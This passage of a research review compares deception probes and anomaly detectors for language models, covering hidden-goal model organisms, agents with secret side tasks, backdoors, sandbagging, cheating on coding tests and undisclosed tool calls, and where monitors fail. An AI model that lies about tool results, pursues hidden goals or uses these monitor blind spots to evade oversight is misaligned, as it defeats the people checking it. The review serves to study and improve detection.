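The unseen styles are only mildly novel, because the model is still giving false answers to factual questions when a prompt tells it to. The probe could have succeeded by recognising the deceptive instruction in any style, since the original version gave equally high scores when the model disobeyed and told the truth. Kumar considers this at least as likely as the probe having learned something about deception itself. The same study's tests on other forms of deception, where most probes failed, are better evidence on whether probes catch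 unanticipated lies.

*Rift* reports that deception probes can transfer between models. Two models don't use the same coordinates for their activations, so a probe trained on one can't be applied directly to the other. *Rift* therefore uses relative representations, which describe each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts. A probe trained on one family of models detected lies in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed. Within a single model, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

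These results suggest that different models represent instructed lying in similar ways, which would help a developer who wants to reuse a probe. They provide less evidence about new forms of deception, because only the average of 0.821 involves a new way of producing lies. The samples were also small, with only 12 facts per subject in one test of transfer between topics. In that test, the lies shared a role-play template while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

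### Training on 28 families of falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far to train a general probe. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. About three quarters are examples from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, and the rest include transcripts in which an assistant misreports what a tool returned. Half of the transcripts are labelled as containing a knowing falsehood, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

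The researchers tested the probes on agents in two collections of computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had a legitimate main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they scored the contrast between "Yes" and "No" on a question about the agent's conduct. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976.

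The difference in AUROC was small, and the probes beat the text monitors on only two of the three largest models. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. On the agent where it was widest, with each detector set to flag 1% of innocent steps, one of the larger probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful phase of an episode than a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. The strongest commercial models did worse as monitors than the best open ones because their providers blocked many of the requests. With full access, the commercial models might have been harder to beat.

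A system prompt assigned the agents their side tasks. The text monitors had no access to that prompt, but the probes had indirect access through the agents' activations. When an agent answered "No" to a question about hidden side tasks, it contradicted an instruction in its own context, and FIBS trains probes to detect this kind of contradiction. SHADE-Arena therefore tests the probes in a new setting, with long episodes and real tool use, more than it tests them on a new form of falsehood.

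But a probe that detected only the instruction would not have scored so well. The researchers counted an agent's steps before it began the side task as innocent, even though the instruction was already in its context, so the probe had to react to what the agent had done. This doesn't show whether the probe would also react to an agent that had invented its own side task. An agent that believed its harmful act was what the user really wanted might say "No" sincerely, and the probe would then have no lie to detect.

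Other tests differed more from the training data. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without being told to. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 questions on these subjects and used a language model from outside China to judge whether they were truthful. All four of their probe designs scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This is good evidence that the probes transfer to lies that arise from a model's ordinary training. However, the researchers kept only answers that the judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, so the probes weren't tested on ambiguous ones. The false answers may also share a recognisable official style, which the probes could be detecting instead of deception.

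How much of this success depended on the larger probes? On most of the larger agents it made little difference, and the linear probes did equally well on the political questions. Kimi K3 was the exception among the agents:

| Probe | AUROC on Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | 0.94 |
| EFC and axial | 0.98 |

The EFC and axial probes also did better when a model followed a planted answer key and then denied that the key had influenced it. On the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe was close to perfect, but so was a much simpler method that compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying the influence. The axial probe beat this method on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters and on two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The larger probes' advantage over linear probes and over simply asking the model therefore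 varies with the test and the model.

### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes succeed where those in an earlier study, *Did you lie?* by Cooney and colleagues, failed. Seven of the eight hidden-goal models in the new tests come from that study's 13 model organisms. The FAR.AI team trained the eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so.

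The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, with the highest score on the Bird Labs model. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that conceal the user's gender, and 0.63 on the maths model, whose belief is in dispute. These results look very different from the balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues found.

Part of the difference may come from the measures. AUROC measures only how reliably lies score above honest statements, while balanced accuracy also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose fine-tuning raises all of a model's scores, so that honest statements fall between 5 and 6 and lies between 7 and 8, but the threshold is still 3. The AUROC is 1, but the detector flags everything, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. For its hidden-goal results, the FAR.AI team set each model's threshold using that model's own honest denials.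 A developer investigating a suspicious model wouldn't know which denials were honest.

The two studies also used different cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged, and only honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes lies that leave no clear trace in the reasoning. In the earlier study, the judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.82, so the test set must have included some cases where the reasoning and the label didn't match.

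The new probes also read six layers instead of one and had a much larger training set. Cooney and colleagues had recommended reading several layers. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the simple comparison of "Yes" and "No" probabilities, which uses no training data, did just as well on the eight models. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The probability-based detector in the earlier study, which performed at chance, used the models' answers to unrelated questions. Asking directly about a specific hidden goal may have mattered as much as training the probe.

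Both results can therefore be correct. Most of these models carry a signal that separates their lies from honest denials, at least when their reasoning acknowledges the lie, but older probes with thresholds set in advance failed to use it. There is also some doubt about what the signal is. In the hidden-goal test, the lies deny a goal that training gave the model, and the honest statements deny goals it never had. Fine-tuning could make a model respond unusually to any mention of its own goal, and a probe might detect that response rather than dishonesty.

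The Bird Labs model provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers trained it to promote the company to business customers and to behave normally towards customers on the free service. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When it described a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. A probe that was responding to the topic should have flagged denials in both settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal while it is serving a free customer. If so, an audit could miss a goal by testing the model only in settings where the model doesn't believe it has that goal.

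### Does more varied training data help?

The evidence is mixed on whether training a probe on many forms of deception helps it detect a new one. Hopkins and colleagues combined several of their datasets and found no improvement on lie types outside the training data. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came within the first 400 examples. Al Zami and colleagues found that asking their role-playing models more varied questions didn't help on Liars' Bench. They also found that a probe trained on all the other datasets together did better than probes trained on a single dataset. But it did only about as well as a direction derived from role play, which used none of the benchmark's lies (0.917 against 0.915, excluding the hardest dataset).

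Varied training data helps when it removes a misleading clue, though removing the clue doesn't add a direction that the probe is missing. If all the lies in the training data are in plain prose, a probe can learn to treat plain prose as part of the signal. Kumar's additional styles prevent this, and the balanced follow-up questions in FIBS prevent the same problem with the words "yes" and "no".

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. However, every training set drew equally from all 28 families. The experiment therefore shows that more examples from the same families help, but it did not test the effect of using fewer or more families.

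Comparing FIBS with the less successful studies also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because FIBS has cleaner labels and the researchers tested its probes on much larger models. Model size alone matters a great deal. All four FIBS designs did far worse on the smallest model in each model family. Hopkins and colleagues found that simply asking Qwen3-235B to identify its own lies, with no training, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while small models were near chance. A direct test would keep the model and the number of transcripts fixed, train probes on 7, 14 or 21 of the deception families, and score them all on the seven families left out of every training set.

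## Does anomaly detection catch misbehaviour that nobody has described?

Anomaly detectors can catch planted faults without training on examples of them. The same detectors catch almost all of the faults on some tasks but do little better than guessing on others, and researchers can't yet predict which tasks those will be. Few of the tests involve deception, because most use a planted trigger or a harmful request.

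### Alice, Bob and the faulty rule

The experiments by Johnston and colleagues cover ten kinds of question, including sums, science questions and questions about which hemisphere a city is in. For each kind, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when given one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when given one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The faulty rule still gives the right answer to some questions.

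The trusted set contains only Alice-like cases, which use four of the Alice-like names and come from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test cases come from the hardest quarter and use the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Both groups are therefore new to the detectors, which have to flag only the Bob-like cases. The table gives average AUROCs for several online detectors, which learn only from the trusted set, and for a supervised probe as a comparison.

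| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution features | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |

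The averages hide large differences between tasks. For the local outlier factor on activations, with scores combined across layers, the AUROCs were:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, modular addition | 0.999 each | 1.000 each |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.583* |
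| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.558* |

An asterisk marks the three tasks on which Llama had not learned to follow Bob's rule for the test questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Excluding these tasks raises Llama's average from 0.762 to 0.84, about the same as Mistral's, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. On city populations and sentiment, Llama had learned the faulty rule and the detector still performed close to chance. EleutherAI concludes from such cases that these methods may not reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice.

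Llama 3.1 is the more capable of the two models, so anomalies may become harder to detect as models improve, though two models are too few to settle the question. Johnston and colleagues point out that this trend would reverse an earlier finding by Bai and colleagues, whose detector of harmful requests worked better on larger models.

The science questions also show how detectors perform when normal behaviour changes. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, which the researchers hadn't intended. So even a correct answer to a hard question was unusual compared with the trusted set, and no online detector scored above 0.65 on this task with Mistral.

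### Faulty reasoning or unfamiliar names?

In the original version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob. EleutherAI reports that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on that version, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned the faulty rule well. But the detector could have succeeded just by detecting that "Alice" was missing.

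Johnston and colleagues added the extra names to prevent this, then ran the same detector, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, on both versions. On every task except modular addition, its AUROC was no higher with the extra names, and in many cases it was much lower. EleutherAI had expected one of its other methods to be unaffected because it used only the outputs of small probes that predicted the model's answer, which should not depend on the name. That method also did significantly worse.

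The extra names don't fully solve the problem. The model had seen all 32 names in training, and it has to represent which group a name belongs to before it can choose a rule. A detector might pick up that representation instead of the faulty reasoning. The modular addition result on Mistral gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers list this task among those where the model failed to learn the faulty rule, yet the AUROC was 0.999.

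The detectors were at least not relying on wrong answers. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.807 where the answers differ. A monitor that saw only the answers could not have distinguished the two rules when the answers were the same.

Giving the detector a batch of unlabelled test cases helped a lot. Quantum entropy, the best offline score, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975, so the activations contained a clear difference that the online detectors had missed.

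### A probe trained on misconceptions

Johnston and colleagues trained the supervised probe in their comparison on automatically generated statements, some correct and some expressing common misconceptions. They modelled it on MacDiarmid and colleagues' successful probe for sleeper agents, but on Mistral it averaged 0.642, well below the anomaly detectors.

The gap between the probe and the local outlier factor is smaller than it looks. The probe's average of 0.642 matches the mean of its scores on just six tasks, and the local outlier factor averages 0.77 on the same six. The probe's scores also varied widely, from 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres to 0.408 on addition. Misconceptions about the world may have more in common with wrong answers about cities than with addition errors.

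The comparison is weak evidence about deception probes in any case, because the probe never learned from examples of deception and the planted fault was a bad rule, not a lie. The questions about cities ask whether a named character, such as Bob, thinks that a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. If Bob's rule gives the wrong figure, a model that answers "Yes" on his behalf may be reporting his opinion accurately, in which case a perfect deception probe would not flag the answer.

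The probe didn't seem to be detecting falsehood either. A falsehood detector should have performed at chance on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and much better on the rest, but the probe's AUROC was 0.629 on the first group and 0.639 on the second.

### How far apart the two behaviours lie

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the variation in the Mahalanobis detector's results. At each layer, it measured the separation between the average activations in Alice-like and Bob-like cases:

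S = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / total variance.

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation vector. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well where S was below 0.01, and that few did badly where S was above 0.1. The two behaviours were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

A simple calculation gives thresholds of about the same size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If S is 0.01, the two averages are about 6.4 units apart, and a probe that measured position along the line between them would separate the groups almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance also includes the ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions, so its AUROC is only about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the averages are about 20 units apart and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations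 don't vary independently, so this is only a rough guide.

A developer can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because measuring it requires examples of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such examples. The best candidate was the variance of the model's outputs, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

Attribution features reflect how the model computes its answer, so they might pick up a shift too small to stand out in the activations. Sometimes they did work better. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. But on sentiment it scored only 0.432 with attribution features, against 0.658 with activations. A developer who didn't know what the fault was couldn't have chosen the right features for each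 task.

In EleutherAI's first round of tests on Mistral, adding attribution features to the activations lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average from 0.871 to 0.850. The averages from this round differ slightly from the later ones. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a network that transforms the activations into a simpler distribution, but on Llama the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results as before. EleutherAI then made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority until it had a substantially new approach.

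### Comparing a suspect model with a matched copy

If ordinary variation hides the misbehaviour, a detector should do better once some of that variation is gone. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove it by predicting it. They start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations, by minimising

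average over prompts x of Σ |h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)|²,

where the sum runs over the layers and h is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. If these prompts contain nothing that triggers the hidden behaviour, the copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations differ:

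score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_suspect(x))].

Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score high, which helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. One of the test models produces a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter, or that express an obsession with another fictional series, don't trigger the quotation, but groups of these prompts scored 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the benign average, respectively.

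For the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any hidden behaviour. The researchers scored the same groups on twelve suspect models and measured how high the relevant ones ranked. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), so third place gives 0.5 and last place about 0.11.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random order |
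|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors that the researchers planted | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Four backdoored models from other groups | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a model that learned to cheat on coding tests, and the top group contained prompts that disclose how an automated grader works. But nearly all of this model's later training involved grading, so the method may have detected that training rather than a tendency to cheat. The researchers had also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to include some. Opus 4.7 judged which groups were relevant, and nobody checked how often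 human judges would agree.

The method produces a ranking instead of an alarm, so it suits an audit of a finished model better than live monitoring. Some groups will rank highest even if the model doesn't misbehave, so a person still has to decide whether the top groups reveal anything. The method may also miss behaviour that begins only after the model has written part of its response, because it examines nothing after the end of the prompt.

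Its central assumption is that ordinary prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaved on common requests, the copy would learn the misbehaviour too, and the difference between the two would disappear.

### Measuring fewer directions

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) filter out most of the background variation. They convert activations into sparse autoencoder features and group the safe examples into clusters. Within a cluster, a few dimensions account for most of the variation. On Llama 3 8B, 22 dimensions out of 16,384 typically capture 90% of it.

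Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, keeps only the features that are most often active in safe data, 200 of them in one configuration. It assigns a new case to the nearest cluster and adds up the differences from the cluster's average:

score(z) = Σ |z_j − μ_j| over the features j that it keeps.

In the earlier example, a shift of 6.4 units gave an AUROC of about 0.63 when the detector used all 4,096 numbers. If the same shift fell within 20 directions and the detector ignored all the others, the AUROC would be above 0.99. But the detector would completely miss a shift in the directions it ignored, so the method depends on misbehaviour affecting features that are common in safe data.

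The researchers trained the detectors on about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the range across six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with labelled unsafe examples | 0.972 to 0.993 | 0.876 to 0.964 |
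| FreqMask-KM | 0.762 to 0.937 | 0.264 to 0.675 |
| Version with adapters trained for each cluster | 0.794 to 0.919 | 0.359 to 0.719 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 to 0.914 | 0.264 to 0.641 |

The two new methods improve only slightly on the Mahalanobis distance, with average scores of 0.904 and 0.909 over the five larger models, compared with 0.893. Restricting the features mattered most on the two largest models. On GPT-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the restriction raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900.

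The probe learned from labelled unsafe data, so Chen and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound rather than a fair comparison. On the larger models, its AUROC is 0.04 to 0.08 higher than their methods'. The difference is much bigger at a fixed false positive rate. On Llama 3 8B, the probe catches 91% of the unsafe cases and FreqMask-KM catches 46%.

A more serious problem appeared when the researchers added two kinds of harmless text that the training data lacked, one of which was ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text.

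Correcting the score in each cluster raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, because the unsafe cases and the new harmless ones fell mostly into different clusters. But fitting the correction required labelled data, consisting of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The corrected method therefore no longer meets the condition that nobody has described the misbehaviour. A new kind of misbehaviour might also fall into a cluster that the correction treats as harmless.

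### Reading what fine-tuning changed

The method in *Watch the Weights*, called WeightWatch, finds the relevant directions without using any examples, normal or anomalous. It subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the fine-tuned one and breaks each difference into directions, ordered by how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's output along them:

W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

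The monitor uses the first 20 output directions u from each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model handles ordinary traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a conversation if any token's similarity falls outside the range recorded so far, then widens the range to include that value.

If n conversations come from the same source, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that this rule raises a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The bound doesn't cover harmless conversations of a new kind. Because each new extreme widens the normal range, the monitor may flag a behaviour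 only the first time it occurs, so somebody has to investigate that alarm.

Across nine models with backdoors, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger (median 100%) and fewer than 1% of harmless conversations. The researchers also tested whether it would flag questions about a subject that a model had been trained to forget, using three models trained by other groups. It flagged 91% for a model that had forgotten Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% for one that had forgotten hazardous biology.

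The median is high, but the monitor did poorly on some models. Another version of the paper covers 13 backdoored models, and on one of them the monitor caught only 44% of the triggered responses. On another model it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic that the monitor had learned to treat as normal.

In a case study, the researchers also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts but only partly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it. One of the directions from the weights cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. In this case, a label-free method found a hidden behaviour that probes for a related concept missed. However, WeightWatch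 needs a base model that had not yet learned the misbehaviour, and it finds only what fine-tuning changed.

The method can also find behaviour that nobody planted for a test. The researchers applied it to three popular open models and looked at the conversations with the most extreme scores. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, these conversations included a cluster about Chinese political ideology. In OLMo, they included requests to write prompts for image generators, which the researchers traced to one of the model's public training datasets.

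### Backdoors as stand-ins for deception

Researchers can label backdoor test cases with certainty because they know which prompts contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues say that researchers use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive in natural settings. Their method tests whether a new case responds to changes in the weights in the same way as trusted examples. It had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models.

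In theory, backdoors should be detectable from how a network responds to small changes in its weights. Changes in some directions quickly damage its normal performance, while changes in other directions have almost no effect on it. A backdoor has to work without disturbing normal behaviour, so it should depend mainly on the second kind of direction. Small changes to the weights will then have uncorrelated effects on normal and triggered answers, which an anomaly detector can pick up.

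This argument may not apply to lying. To claim falsely that a booking went through, an assistant has to read the error message, work out what the user expects and write a plausible reply. It uses the same abilities in honest work, so only the choice to misreport differs. A detector that looks for separate mechanisms might therefore find little unusual, although Christiano hopes that a full explanation of the model's normal reasons would expose the difference.

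Some papers on backdoors use "deception" in another sense. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, combine four detectors that learn only from normal behaviour and report 96% accuracy at detecting harmful cases. The models they tested produce violent or hateful text after a trigger word. Chaudhary and Barez use "deception" to mean that a model hides the internal signs of this behaviour from the monitor, which does not require the model to say anything it believes is false.

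Two of the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to testing deception. In one of them, the model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The method scored prompts with multiple-choice questions about 13 standard deviations above the benign average. The model's behaviour is a form of hidden underperformance, but researchers trained it to respond to a password, so by the standard of Smith and colleagues the behaviour may be a reflex rather than strategic deception.

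Political censorship is the only behaviour in these tests that came from a company's ordinary training of its models, and the results for it were the weakest. On DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues also caution that their comparison can't establish whether anyone intended the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much better on political falsehoods, but they were trained on labelled falsehoods, applied to finished answers and run mostly on larger models. The anomaly detector compared only how two models process the question, before either had given a false answer.

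## How do the two compare on the same unseen failures, and what do false alarms cost?

A direct comparison would train a deception probe and an anomaly detector on the same model and test both on a form of deception new to each. None of the experiments described so far does this. Johnston and colleagues compared their anomaly detectors with a probe trained on misconceptions, and Chen and colleagues used a probe trained on labelled examples of unsafe text. The nearest substitute is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in May 2026. It excludes seven kinds of failure from the training data and measures how many of them a supervised detector catches, both alone and combined with an anomaly detector.

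### Seven failures kept out of training

Companies train their safety classifiers on large collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that an existing classifier wasn't trained on. Developers would soon add any that researchers did find to the next training set. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own detectors from pretrained models on deliberately narrow data. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each reply actually was. This gave them 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

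The supervised detector is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned on these conversations to estimate the probability that a new one is unsafe. In four of the seven test sets, the prompts are unlike those in training. One set contains jailbreaks, and another contains insecure code written by the assistant. The other two involve deception about tool calls. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded. In the "hidden tool calls" set, it makes a call that nobody asked for and doesn't mention it. For example, when a user asks whether 17 is prime, the assistant first sends an email with the user's profile and conversation log attached.

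The remaining three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies. The assistant flatters the user extravagantly, tries to gain control over the user, or engages in "scheming", the benchmark's term for writing out a private plan to cause harm without being noticed.

To check that these failures were new, the researchers used a language model as a judge to look for each of them in the guard model's training data. The judge found matches for controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the training conversations, and for each of the other six failures in at most 2.9%. The researchers attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge. Still, controlling behaviour may be the least novel of the seven failures, and the guard model catches it most often.

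### How much the anomaly detectors add

Feng and colleagues tested two main anomaly detectors, both of which learn only from the safe conversations. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations at the last token. The other uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model to predict safe conversations, so a conversation with high perplexity is probably unlike them.

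They add the anomaly score to the guard model's score:

S(combined) = S(guard) + λ S(anomaly).

The weight λ was set to the largest value that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This keeps the unseen failures out of the tuning, as a fair test requires, but it also limits the anomaly detector's influence.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model's average recall was 38.8%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%. But these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, of which each version caught about 91%. On the seven unseen failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 39.2% with both added.

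| Unseen failure | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

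The anomaly detectors helped most with jailbreaks, which often contain strange-looking text, such as a request written in code. They hardly helped with tool-call deception. In one of these conversations, a program returns an error and the assistant says it has created the user's workout playlist. Every word would be normal if the call had worked. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few suspicious ones barely change the score, whereas flattery tends to make many tokens surprising. Adding perplexity to the distance even reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

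The researchers also plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, while the tool-call and insecure-code conversations lay far from it. Adding the distance from this line increased recall on those conversations by the largest proportion, but the absolute increases were tiny. Recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 3.6%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

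The benefit also depends on the threshold. Adding the distance raised average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false positive rate, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. Some of this variation may be chance, because about 11 of the test set's 2,160 familiar safe conversations determine the strictest threshold and about 43 determine the loosest. A developer could also get much of the improvement without an anomaly detector by accepting more false positives, since the guard model alone catches 44.1% at a 2% false positive rate.

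Other ways of detecting novelty did less well. The researchers trained five guard models and used the highest score among them, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The models mostly agreed, and average recall fell to 37.1%.

Adding anomaly detectors can help more than using a larger guard model. With both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 36.7% recall, slightly above the 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model. However, the smaller system runs a second model to measure perplexity, and neither system detected more than 1% of either kind of tool-call deception.

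### Labels for other failures

A real developer would train a guard model on more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, so Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would do the same job as an anomaly detector. For each of the seven failures, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six, then measured its recall on the one left out.

Some of any improvement could come from the test sets resembling one another, because the researchers chose them to differ from the training data but not from each other. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate the effects of resemblance and variety, the researchers also trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other failures, and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety itself helps,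 a single model trained on all six failures should do better than the six models together.

On Gemma 2 9B it did clearly better on scheming, catching 81.6% against 58.4%, and on hidden tool calls, catching 40.7% against 23.5%. On the other failures it did about equally well or worse. The six separate models had an advantage because each could flag a different 1% of safe conversations, for a combined total of up to 6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps with some unseen failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

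Their figures also show higher recall on unseen failures with additional labels than with anomaly detectors. On Gemma 2 9B, the guard models trained on the six other failures caught 51.8% of the left-out failure on average, while the best combination with anomaly detectors, trained on the narrow data, caught 39.2%. Additional labels did better on all six base models, with average recalls of 33% to 52%, compared with 27% to 39% for anomaly detectors.

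| Unseen failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Narrow labels, distance and perplexity | Labels for the six other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 89.7% | 88.5% |

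Training with labels worked much better on the three failures that involve deception or concealment. But two of those three are closely related, and a developer facing a wholly new failure would have no similar labelled failure to train on. MOOD also has no separate test set of honest conversations with tool calls, so a guard model that had learned to distrust tool calls in general would get the same recall as one that had learned to recognise deception about them.

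A stricter test also excludes related failures from training. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes and guard models, divides its data into rule violations and general safety problems. Detectors trained on rule violations had an average AUROC of 0.552 on seven safety benchmarks, and no more than 0.60 on any of them. Training on the safety benchmarks, varied as they were, didn't carry over to professional rules, where the average was 0.476, with 0.294 on finance and 0.314 on law. Detectors trained on the same family they were tested on scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

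### A guard model is not a deception probe

MOOD's supervised detector is a guard model that reads a finished conversation, so its activations record how it interprets the text. A deception probe reads the activations of the model that is speaking, which may represent the truth as well as the lie. The guard model's failure on tool-call deception therefore doesn't show that a probe would fail. The FIBS probes, for example, had labelled cases of assistants misreporting what a tool returned, and did well on agents.

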